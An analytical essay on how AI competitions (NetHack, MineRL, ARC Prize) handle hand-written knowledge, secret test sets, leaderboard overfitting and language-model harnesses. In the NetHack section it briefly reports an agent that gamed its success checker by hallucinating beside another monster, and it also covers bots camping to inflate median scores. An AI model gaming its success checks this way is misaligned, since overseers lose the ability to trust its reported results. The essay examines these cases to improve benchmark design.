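The NetHack Challenge ran from June to October 2021 and drew 631 submissions. Entrants could use any method and any amount of training, as long as the finished program played through the NetHack Learning Environment and stayed within time and computing limits during the test. The organisers, Hambro and colleagues, offered prizes in four categories: best overall, best agent with a neural network, best agent without one, and best from an academic or independent team. They wanted agents with and without neural networks to compete directly, so no entry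 could win both of those prizes.

In the final phase, each submission played 4,096 games. The organisers assigned the hero's role, which could be a strong Valkyrie or a weak Tourist, so that teams could not specialise in an easy one. They ranked entries by number of wins, then median score, then mean score.

Symbolic bots took the top three places overall in the NetHack Challenge. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, almost three times that of the best neural entry. No agent won any of the over half a million games played. On the challenge's website, the organisers report that both winning symbolic teams had intended to enter the neural track, but found that their symbolic methods scaled much better. These teams had plenty of experience with machine learning, so the result doesn't simply reflect which kind of specialist entered.

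The threefold gap probably understates the advantage of rules, because the best neural entry, RAPH, was partly hand-written. Its network took control when a monster came within a set distance, and chose among 19 actions, such as moving, shooting and waiting. Hand-written routines handled exploration, eating and inventory. The network's inputs were also hand-designed features.

Kakao Brain, which built the best fully neural entry, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps using 16 graphics processors. The team also built in human knowledge by training separate networks for five of NetHack's roles and giving each its own shaped reward. The Rogue network, for instance, earned extra reward for killing monsters with thrown weapons. Learned agents therefore lost to hand-written bots in NetHack even with over a thousand times MineRL's training budget and no restrictions on hand-made rewards.

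### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend first turns the screen into a record of the game. The record covers every level the bot has visited, including the items there, where the stairs lead, how old the corpses are and how often the bot has searched each square for hidden doors. NetHack shows only one level at a time, so a player without such a record soon loses track of the others.

The program then chooses a strategy, meaning a routine of several actions for one purpose, such as exploring a level. A more urgent strategy can interrupt a less urgent one. If a monster appears while the hero is exploring, the combat strategy takes over. If the hero is badly hurt in the fight, emergency healing interrupts the combat.

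In combat, the program scores each of 34 possible actions and performs the one with the highest score. The hero can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, which scares away many monsters. The damage calculations come from NetHack's source code and a wiki that players maintain.

They wrote three rules for food. The hero eats fresh, safe corpses until full. If there are none, it waits until it is hungry and then eats collected rations. If it is about to faint, it prays, but no more than once every 500 turns, because the gods punish frequent prayer. These rules improved the results considerably, especially for roles that fight poorly.

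Its overall plan is to stay on the first dungeon level until the hero reaches experience level 8 and then descend quickly, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024). This worked best for Valkyries, and about one in 20 of them scored more than 30,000.

### Why learned agents fell behind

A programmer can give a bot a plan lasting thousands of moves by writing "find the town, then visit the temple." A reinforcement learning agent has to discover that plan from rewards that may arrive long after the moves that earned them. Hambro and colleagues see this as the main advantage of the symbolic bots. Developers could also copy facts such as a monster's abilities from the game's wiki into these bots, while nobody had a good way to give a neural network the same facts.

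The interface caused further trouble. One key can mean different things depending on the game's current prompt, and throwing a dagger takes three key presses. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* adds that many learned agents received little or no information about the game's menus, so they could not easily tell whether one was open. The organisers noticed that agents trained with one of the sample programs often got stuck exploring menus instead of playing. Part of the gap therefore comes from the information the networks received, and is weak evidence about learning itself.

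In Minecraft's open track, by contrast, a learned agent beat a largely hand-written one. NetHack represents each monster and object by a text symbol that a program can read directly, and its rules are public. In Minecraft, an agent has to recognise trees and ore in a small image. Hand-written bots do best when the programmer knows the game's rules and the bot can read the game's state. Many benchmarks that present tasks as text also meet these conditions.

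### Playing for the median

The scoring rule affected how the bots played. No agent could win, so the median score decided the ranking. A cautious plan that keeps weak characters alive a little longer can raise the median, but a risky plan that doubles the score in the best quarter of games does not change it.

Many entrants therefore "camped" on the safe upper levels, where the hero could earn points by killing weak monsters. The best and third-best neural entries seem to have kept their heroes almost entirely on the first level. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a hero who doesn't explore runs out of food. The second-best symbolic entry and the best neural one also appear to have ended games once they reached a certain score, to avoid running out of time. The organisers concluded that future contests should reward progress, for instance by counting achievements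 along the way.

A measure of progress can also fail. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a NetHack character who lives several levels down. The agent was recorded as succeeding in 40 per cent of games, an unprecedented rate. But the program that checked for success only looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the hero, and a hallucinating hero sees monsters as other creatures. The agent could therefore pass by hallucinating beside some other monster.

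### Learning from the winning bot

AutoAscend could also produce an unlimited number of recorded games for a network to copy. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained networks on such recordings to predict both which of its strategies AutoAscend was following and which key it would press. The networks played better than earlier neural agents but still worse than AutoAscend.

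In the terms of the MineRL contests, such a network is a learned agent with no if-then rules, and a reviewer who read only its code would find no hardcoding. But it learned from a program full of if-then rules, and the list of strategies came from AutoAscend's developers.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* comes closer to a controlled experiment on hand-written knowledge than either contest. It tested 14 language models on NetHack under two conditions. In one, the model chose individual game commands, and in the other it chose among 78 hand-written skills, such as "explore" and "fight". Both conditions used the same software to track the state of the game, so the test measures the value of the skills alone.

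| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Hand-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.98% |
| In-game score | 84 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $0.59 |

GPT-5 reached the fourth dungeon level in 84 per cent of games with the skills and in 3 per cent without them. The cost fell because a skill makes many moves without calling the model.

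The skills still helped after training. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* also reports reinforcement learning on a small model, Qwen-3.5-4B. Training raised the model's average depth from 1.17 to 1.54 levels with single commands, and from 2.45 to 5.51 with skills. Both versions received the same number of training updates, but one skill can cover many moves, so the version with skills was trained on more of the game.

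### From one per cent to a win

That experiment measured progress with a score from BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on several games. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the score depends on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the hero reaches. BALROG uses records of human games to estimate how often a player who gets that far goes on to win. A hero who hides on the first level therefore scores very low.

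By 2026, the best game on BALROG's leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, had reached 20.61 per cent. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an older model, GPT-5.6, write code and search a complete log of its past moves. Its best first game reached 25.66 per cent. When the model played five games in a row in the same dungeon and kept the log, its best result was 40.8 per cent. That figure isn't comparable with the others, because the model could learn the dungeon's layout and dangers from its earlier deaths.

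The log contains no advice about NetHack. Glyphbox, by contrast, is a harness built for the game, with ready-made commands for finding paths and exploring. Its best result was 12.56 per cent, but it used the older GPT-5.2, so the two results do not show which kind of software helps more.

On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack on a public server. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes it was the first win by a language model. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny had built Glyphbox earlier that year, convinced that a model would need a carefully handcrafted harness to win. Kenny wrote no code for the winning game. Astra wrote its own harness and could consult outside information, including the game's source code.

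BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page still describes a hand-coded symbolic policy as the best NetHack agent. The 2021 contest ranked wins before scores, so under its rules Astra's win would beat AutoAscend's record. But one win in three attempts, with one of the easiest roles, is weak evidence of how Astra would do over 4,096 games with roles it had not chosen.

Two hand-coded bots had won earlier versions of the game. One did so in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick the developers soon blocked. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) consider all the wins up to Astra's narrow because they depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles. Their company, Antithesis, makes software that searches for bugs in other programs. In November 2026 it reported that its search, with help from AI agents, finds a winning sequence of moves within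 five minutes for nearly 80 per cent of starting dungeons. This is the most reliable result so far, but it measures something different from a contest, because a search can try many continuations of the same game and a contest entry has only one life.

Something similar happened in Minecraft in October 2026. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, told four agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, but gave them no plan for doing so. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and won after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a human-written library for Minecraft bots, but received no other game-specific tools.

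The agents' programs are the kind of code that MineRL's reviewers looked for in 2021, but they mostly don't count as hand-engineered because a model wrote them. The model learned about Minecraft from text that people wrote, but it had to turn that knowledge into working code by itself. A competition with open rules can now test whether a system can build its own bot, which no entrant's system could do in 2021.

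### Goals that nobody can program

In 2021, MineRL's organisers also ran a sister contest called BASALT, whose tasks had no programmed reward. One task was to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Entrants received recordings of people doing each task, and human judges compared the results.

The contest was meant to encourage methods that learn from human feedback, but entrants could use any method, including hand-written rules. The argument for allowing such rules starts from the contest's lack of an automatic reward. In ObtainDiamond, the game awards points automatically, so an author can write a rule, run it a thousand times overnight and keep whatever raises the score. In the waterfall task, the author needs a person to look at the results, because no program can reliably tell whether a picture is scenic. If this makes hardcoding slow and brittle enough, learning should win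 without a ban, and the organisers need not argue with entrants about edge detectors or spend weeks reading code.

A goal can be hard to program even when much of the behaviour that achieves it is easy to program, which weakens this argument. No formula defines a scenic waterfall, but a program that climbs a hill, pours out the water, walks away and turns round is a reasonable start. The winning team in 2021 took a similar approach, using a hand-written controller based on its knowledge of the tasks to determine what the agent did next. The agent learned to navigate from the human recordings and used a trained image classifier to recognise its surroundings (Goecks et al., 2021).

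Using human judges therefore made it harder to win with rules alone, but the score still mixed learning with the entrants' knowledge. That matters less if the aim is an agent that does what people want, since a hybrid that pleases the judges has achieved it. For a contest meant to measure learning, the bigger problem was that entrants knew all four tasks in advance. The organisers could have kept some tasks secret until the programs were submitted, as Procgen's organisers did with four of its games, so a controller written for waterfalls would have been little help.

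## Secret test sets in the ARC competitions

The ARC competitions restrict hand-engineering mainly by keeping the test puzzles secret. Programs full of hand-written rules have won prizes, but most narrow rules are useless on the test. Each puzzle has its own solution, so a rule such as "fill every closed blue outline with red" solves at most one puzzle, and the official score comes from puzzles the programmer has never seen. Programmers can still encode general knowledge about ARC puzzles, for example that many of them involve symmetry.

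### Who can see the tasks

ARC Prize sorts its tasks into three tiers. Anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. The foundation uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models. These models run on their makers' computers, so the foundation has to send the tasks to those companies, which must agree not to keep the data. The foundation also turns off web search during these tests, since a search query could reveal a task online. It still expects some leakage over time.

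Only a few trusted parties have access to the private tasks used to rank entries in the Kaggle competition. Entries run without an internet connection, so a program cannot send the tasks to its developer.

Kaggle publishes two rankings. Entrants see their scores on one hidden set while the contest runs, and the final ranking uses another. Kaggle calls the first ranking the public leaderboard, although in the ARC contests its tasks are hidden too.

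The foundation normally tests commercial models only if their providers earn more than $10 million a month, because it expects paying customers to push such companies towards generally useful models and away from ones tuned to grid puzzles. But a high ARC score is also good advertising, which gives these companies a commercial reason to tune their models to the puzzles.

### From hand-written operations to trained networks

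Three Kaggle contests took place before 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*:

| Year | Puzzles | Teams | Winning score | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Version 1 | 913 | About 20% | Search over hand-written operations |
| 2024 | Version 1 | 1,430 | 53.5% | Test-time training |
| 2025 | Version 2 | 1,455 | 24% | Artificial puzzles and test-time training |

The program that won in 2020 used brute force. Its author wrote a library of simple operations on grids, such as cropping, mirroring and recolouring. The program tried combinations of these operations until it found one that turned every example input into the matching output, then applied it to the new grid. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 combinations of two steps, a million of three and 100 million of four. The program therefore only has time to try combinations of a few steps, and the author's choice of operations largely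 determines which puzzles it can solve. If the library has no operation for making coloured cells fall to the bottom, the program may be unable to solve a puzzle that requires it.

This was a hand-engineered solution, and secrecy did not stop it because the hidden puzzles drew on the same ideas as the public ones. Vakde observes that every concept needed for version 1's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training puzzles. An author could write an operation for each recurring idea in the public puzzles and expect it to be useful again. The foundation calculated in its report on the 2024 contest that the 2020 entries, taken together, solved 49 per cent of the private puzzles with variants of this search. The approach dominated for another three years, during which the Swiss laboratory Lab42 held two smaller contests.

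Test-time training replaced it in 2024. A network normally stops learning before the test begins. In test-time training, the program trains the network further on each new puzzle, using the puzzle's few solved examples. Three or four examples are far too few, so the program makes more by turning, mirroring and recolouring them. There are eight ways to turn or mirror a square grid and 3,628,800 ways to rearrange ten colours, so one puzzle has up to 29 million versions. The program needs only a small sample of these.

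People still contributed some knowledge here, because they had to know that a puzzle keeps a consistent rule when it is rotated or its colours are swapped. Rotating a handwritten digit, by contrast, can change the correct answer, since an upside-down 6 is a 9. This contribution is much smaller than a library of operations, and it includes no solutions to particular kinds of puzzle.

A team called MindsAI beat the 53.5 per cent score that year with 55.5 per cent, but it was ineligible for a prize because it did not publish its code.

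The 2025 winner, NVARC, combined test-time training with earlier training on artificial puzzles. NVIDIA, where the team worked, says that its network of 4 billion weights outperformed far larger and more expensive models on the benchmark, which suggests that preparing for one type of puzzle can improve results considerably. Although the network learned its solutions, the designers chose the kinds of puzzle it practised on. Some of the MineRL teams had similarly used their knowledge of Minecraft to decide how to divide the training data.

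Hand-written knowledge was still useful in 2025. Case and Danger later combined NVARC's entry with AlexNot, their solver that uses no neural network, and the combination scored 31.53 per cent on the Kaggle leaderboard, 7.5 points more than NVARC's winning score. The two scores may come from different hidden sets, so the difference is only a rough estimate of what AlexNot's hand-built pattern-matchers added.

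### The results of December 2026

Nobody had reached the competition's target of 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025. ARC Prize announced in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* that 2026 would be the last year for these puzzles and that the top entry would receive the grand prize whatever its score.

The guarantee proved unnecessary. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*, results released on 4 December showed four teams above 85 per cent. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 per cent, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from the hidden part of the test. Tufa Labs, a small research company, came second. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent and Chen came second, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

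Faisal attributes the year's progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". Symbolic reasoning could mean that people wrote rules into the entries, or that a model wrote its own programs during the test. Only the first would make the entries hand-engineered. All the winning entries are open source, so other researchers can check which it was.

One lesser result from 2026 is easier to interpret. A network with 76 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as the 2025 winner, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It was trained from scratch rather than built on a language model already trained on much of the web.

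### Tufa Labs and The Duck

More is known about how Tufa Labs' entry worked in June, when it won the first interim prize for ARC-AGI-3 as The Duck. As ARC Prize describes it, The Duck treats each game as a programming problem. A language model, Qwen 3.6, receives the state of the game as variables in a live Python session. It writes code, runs it, makes a move, looks at the result and repeats the process. It can view the board as a picture or a grid of characters, and zoom in on parts of it with a segmentation tool. When the conversation grows too long, the software deletes the oldest messages but keeps the original instructions, so the model can keep playing indefinitely.

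After finding that hand-crafted tools hurt performance, the team credited its gains to better underlying models and the model's ability to use pictures. But the segmentation tool is also hand-crafted, so the finding probably applies only to tools that give the model instructions for playing.

ARC Prize reports the finding without figures, and Tufa Labs has a stake in it. In an interview on MLST, a podcast it sponsors, Tufa Labs cited the "bitter lesson" as an argument against hand-built harnesses. This is computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake methods built on human knowledge. But the third-placed entry, from a different entrant, also supports the finding. Its author had built a system to generate several candidate moves and choose among them, and the entry's best run had all of that switched off.

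The second-placed entry is weak evidence on the other side, because it used the same model and official template as the third and added hand-written rules about where to click. One rule stopped the agent from clicking on a type of object for the rest of a level if earlier clicks on it had never changed anything. Each rule is easy to switch off separately, so anyone with the code can measure how much it helps.

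If Tufa Labs is right about the source of its gains, part of the rise in contest scores comes from models trained by companies outside the contest. Alibaba trained Qwen, and Google trained Gemma, the model in the other two entries. Entrants who replaced last year's model with a newer one would probably have improved their scores without a new idea.

### Learning from the scoreboard

Entrants can learn a little about a secret test from each score they receive. For example, a team could submit a program that answers only puzzles with grids larger than 20 by 20 cells. The team would learn from the score how many of those puzzles it can solve.

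Choosing the best of many attempts has a similar effect, even if nobody intends to cheat. Suppose a program reliably solves 15 of 100 hidden puzzles and has an even chance on 20 others, depending on arbitrary settings such as the order in which it tries its operations. Its average score is 25. If a team submits 100 versions with different settings, and luck affects each version independently, the expected score of the best one is

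15 + E[max of 100 draws from Binomial(20, ½)] ≈ 15 + 15.5 = 30.5

The team appears to have gained 5.5 points, but on 100 new puzzles of the same kind, that version would score 25 on average, the same as every other version.

Version 1 of ARC was exposed to this problem for years. In its report on the 2024 contest, the foundation acknowledged that all four contests since 2020 had used the same 100 private puzzles, and that organisers had given entrants as many as 10,000 scores on them. Nobody knows how much this raised the results. It cannot explain most of the rise from 20 to 53.5 per cent, which came with a change of method, but it makes small differences between entries hard to trust.

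The best-known breach of this kind happened in the ImageNet contest, in which programs named the objects in photographs. The organisers kept the correct labels for the test photographs secret and let each team submit results to their server twice a week. In June 2015 they announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, when the rule would have allowed about 48 submissions. More than 40 came within five days in March. The organisers asked the team to stay away for 12 months, and Baidu apologised.

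Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58 per cent, just ahead of Google's 4.82. On a test of 100,000 photographs, such a rate typically varies by about 0.066 points through luck. The luckiest of 200 independent attempts would be about 0.18 points below the average (2.75 times the typical variation), which is three-quarters of Baidu's lead. Baidu's attempts were not independent, since they came from similar networks, so the gain from luck would have been smaller. But a team that studies each score before its next attempt can gain more than it would by luck alone.

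A cap on submissions works only if the organizers know who is submitting, as the 30 accounts showed. The ARC contests now have a stronger safeguard. According to ARC Prize, entrants must publish their code before they receive their official private scores. They can tune their programs to the live leaderboard, but the final ranking comes from puzzles they have had no feedback on. In 2026 teams submitted 98,208 entries, or about 12 each, so they had many chances to learn from the live leaderboard.

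### Lookalike puzzles

Keeping the test puzzles secret offers limited protection if they closely resemble the public ones, even if none of them leak. A developer can make so many variations of the public puzzles that any hidden puzzle is likely to resemble one of them.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how to do this with a language model. The developer has the model write and solve new puzzles in the style of ARC, checks the answers with a program, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the cycle. This process can produce millions of puzzles. A model trained this way has less need to work out a new rule during the test, because it has probably practised on similar puzzles. The foundation believes this has happened with leading models on versions 1 and 2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

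Its evidence includes reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's files store colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor what the numbers mean. The model still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers.

This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a model that picked two different names at random from ARC's ten colours would match both numbers once in 90 attempts. The model had almost certainly encountered ARC's format in training. But the colour code and hundreds of puzzles had been public since 2019, so the model could have learned the code from ordinary web pages. The example therefore does not show that private puzzles leaked or that Google trained on mass-produced imitations. It also cannot show how much the familiarity helped, since knowing that 3 means green does not help to solve a puzzle.

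The foundation treats training on imitations of its tasks differently depending on who does it. Kaggle entrants may use as many artificial puzzles as they like, and NVARC won a prize that way. For commercial models, *ARC-AGI-3* classes training on lookalike games as "domain-specific overfitting", and the foundation tries to keep the effects of such training off the official leaderboard. This distinction is defensible because a Kaggle winner has to publish its method, so readers can see how the team prepared, while a company's training data is usually secret and its score is presented as a measure of general ability.

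### Games designed to differ

For version 3, the foundation tried to make imitation less useful. It released 25 public games and kept 110 hidden, 55 semi-private and 55 private. Version 2 had roughly ten public tasks for each private one. Version 3's public games are meant only to demonstrate the format, and the foundation deliberately left out many of the mechanics that appear in the hidden games.

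The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to produce the games for ARC-AGI-3. Each game combines several mechanics and has a series of levels. The first level is easy and introduces the basics without instructions, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The studio gives each game a four-character code and keeps its real name secret, because a name could reveal the goal.

The studio also tested 414 candidate games on 486 people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them finished every level without help. The foundation's final collection has 135 games, about a third of the candidates.

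To keep the games distinct, the foundation compared the lengths of the programs that solve them. Let *A* and *B* be the lengths of two programs that each solve one game, and *C* the length of a single program that solves both. The foundation considers the games too similar if

*C* ≤ ½ (*A* + *B*)

Two games with a lot in common can share code. For example, if each game takes 200 lines to solve separately but one program of 190 lines solves both, the designers should change or drop one of the games.

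The threshold is more lenient than it looks. If the two 200-line solutions have 160 lines in common, the combined program needs those 160 lines once, plus 40 lines for each game. The total of 240 exceeds 200, so the games pass although they share four-fifths of their solutions. If *A* and *B* are the shortest possible solutions, *C* can't be shorter than either, because it solves both games. The inequality can then hold only if all three lengths are equal. Real programs are seldom as short as possible, so the test can catch some closely related games, but on its own it mainly removes near-duplicates. The foundation presents it as a practical check and also relies on its designers to avoid repeating themselves or copying existing video games.

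The developer of the third-placed entry in June found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score, which is some evidence that the public games are a poor guide to the hidden ones. The designers wanted this, but it also makes honest development harder. A company can still train its models on invented games, because the format is public.

The foundation also defends the benchmark by trying to release a new version about every year, so that models face fresh tasks as the older ones become familiar. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

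### Comparing public and hidden scores

A program tuned to the public tasks should do worse on hidden ones. So when outside developers ask to be listed on the verified leaderboard, ARC Prize runs their program on both public and semi-private tasks and accepts the score only if the two results are close. This check does not apply to the Kaggle contest.

| Version | Largest accepted gap | Set the foundation expects to be easier |
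|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 10 percentage points | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 percentage points | About equal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 15 percentage points | Semi-private |

The limit for version 2 is so tight that chance could decide the outcome. With 120 puzzles in each set, and treating each set as a random sample, the standard deviation of the gap for a program that solves a share *p* of such puzzles is

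√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / 120)

For a program that solves half the tasks, this is about 6.5 points. Even without overfitting, such a program would exceed the three-point limit nearly two-thirds of the time. The foundation matched the difficulty of the two sets, so they should be more alike than random samples, and the failure rate should be lower. Even so, a gap of four or five points would be weak evidence of overfitting.

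The foundation has contradicted itself about which games in version 3 are harder. *ARC-AGI-3*, from April 2026, calls the public games "intentionally easier", but the later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. The policy may reflect results that came in after the launch. If it is right, a program that wasn't tuned to the public games should score higher on the semi-private ones. A program tuned to the public games might score the same on both sets, and the check would pass it because there would be no gap between the scores.

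The check can also miss training on imitations, because such training may raise both scores together. The foundation watches for a narrowing gap between the scores as a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked, but the gap also narrows when models get better, since a model that solves every task has no gap.

### Published code and penalties

Reading the code is a more direct way to find hand-engineering. Prize-winners in the Kaggle contest must release everything they wrote under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, and any third-party code must be open source. Minixhofer wanted a requirement like this after finding the stolen answers in the pet-adoption contest. It lets other researchers find hand-written rules and rerun the program without them, but it does not ban such rules.

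A strong team may forgo the prize rather than publish its code, as MindsAI did in 2024, and then the official winner is not the best entry. Published code also carries human work from one contest to the next. NVARC built on the test-time training of 2024, and The Duck resembles a harness that researchers at Duke University had already developed. A later winner's score therefore partly reflects earlier teams' work, and a newcomer can start with methods close to the best available.

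For the verified leaderboard, the foundation also reads outside developers' code before running it, to check that it does not record the hidden tasks or send them to an unknown service. If the foundation suspects someone of targeting the hidden sets, it investigates with advice from a panel of three outside academics. It can remove the result and bar the developer from future tests, permanently if necessary. It promises to be open about the outcome, whereas MineRL's organisers never fully explained the disqualification of their 2020 winner.

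## Restricting the software around a language model

Organisers who can't inspect or retrain a commercial language model still control the harness, the software around it, where developers can add human knowledge in plain English. For example, a developer might include instructions to press every key once, write down what changed and then look for a goal. A model that follows these instructions gets credit for the developer's insight into how such games work.

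ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with a rule against nearly all such help. On the official leaderboard, every model received the same system prompt (the instructions a model reads before anything else), which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Three more sentences contain a request for an action and the rules that the last action in the reply counts and the whole reply carries over to the next turn. ARC Prize provided no tools for running code and no advice on strategy. It accepted that a company might still run tools behind its own interface, where outsiders could not see them.

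The rule targets two kinds of overfitting, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls task-specific and domain-specific. Task-specific overfitting occurs when a developer who knows the public games builds or trains an agent and then scores it on those games. Nobody can prove that a designer never looked at the public games, so the foundation keeps all scores on them off the official leaderboard. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when a developer prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or writing strategies for such games into its harness. Even the choice of tools can count as domain-specific preparation. Testing on hidden games doesn't detect domain-specific overfitting, because advice about how ARC games usually work is as useful on a hidden game as on a public one.

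Harness builders got a separate community leaderboard, where they report their own scores. The first argument began on launch day, when the company Symbolica announced a score of 36 per cent on the public games. Its harness, Arcgentica, has one agent direct four others, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, on the forum Hacker News, lairv pointed out that the result was ineligible for the official leaderboard because it used a harness, although the harness's developers said it was not specific to ARC. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Both descriptions can be partly true, because splitting work between agents is a general technique, but the instructions each agent receives can be full of advice about one kind of game.

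### A test on two games

The foundation supported its rule with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that let the model search its own history with Python code. In a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with Duke's. In another game, BP35, it scored 0 per cent with or without Duke's harness. The foundation concluded that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

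These two games are poor evidence for that conclusion, because neither was among the three the researchers had worked on. The 97.1 per cent score was on an unseen game, which suggests that the harness did carry over at least once. To demonstrate overfitting, the foundation would have needed to compare the average gains on the three familiar games and the other 22. It describes the results as "extreme bimodal performance across the two sets" but publishes no averages.

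BP35 may simply be a hard game. The Duke team later built PRO-LONG, the log-keeping harness also used to play NetHack, which has a prompt of only about 30 lines. Fox and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 averaged 42.4 per cent with it across all 25 public games. Fable 5, a stronger Anthropic model that was allowed more moves, averaged 97.4 per cent, counting the better of up to two runs per game. That average leaves 65 points missing across the 25 games, so Fable 5 must have scored at least 35 per cent on every game, including BP35. A better model could evidently make progress on BP35 with a general harness, though that one game cost $298. By then the team could study every public game, so this result doesn't test transfer either.

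With the harness, Opus 4.6 read the boards and formatted its answers well enough to nearly master TR87. Trouble with reading the boards or formatting answers therefore doesn't explain its score of zero without the harness, but poor memory or poor strategy might.

### What the official harness threw away

At first the foundation blamed the models for the low scores. The best had scored 0.5 per cent at launch, and in May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays, describes three common failures. Models worked out what one key did but not how the game worked, mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris or Frogger, and finished levels without learning anything they could use on the next. In one game, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 moves while misunderstanding what clicking did,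 and never recovered on the second level, which required understanding it correctly.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offered another explanation for the low scores. OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored 7.8 per cent on a set of puzzle games. They looked through its attempts and traced much of the trouble to two features of the official harness.

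OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the harness accepts one action per reply, so in a game of 200 moves the model had to work out the situation again up to 200 times.

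The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board of 64 by 64 cells takes up 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 boards. The shortest game that Fox and colleagues' agent regularly completed took it about 157 moves. A model playing such a game under the official harness would have lost the record of its first experiments well before the end.

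OpenAI switched on two settings it already uses in its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. It reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear which mattered more.

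Commentators soon made the harness's effect look larger than it was. Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) compared the 38.3 per cent with Sol's 7.8 and said the harness multiplied the model's score by about five. But the 38.3 comes from the public games and the 7.8 from the semi-private ones. On the same games, the gain was just under threefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares Sol's 38.3 with the official 30.2 per cent of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison favours Sol, which scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones even under the official harness.

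According to The Decoder, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed. General settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" were acceptable if every customer could use them. He said that letting each company use its own settings created "a potential parity issue", but that organisers could tolerate it if they reported the settings and the cost. This was a change from March, when the official leaderboard was to use no harness at all.

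OpenAI's finding also weakens part of the analysis from May. A model that loses its reasoning after every move would likely finish levels without learning from them. But lost memory less easily explains why a model would mistake a new game for Tetris.

### Two labelled conditions

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two ways. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. These are the scores on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest $100:

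| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

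The Provider Adapter scored higher than the Standard harness and cost less at every setting. Its lead ranged from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. With the adapter and reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where both harnesses finished a game at the same setting, the adapter's runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and took less than a third of the time.

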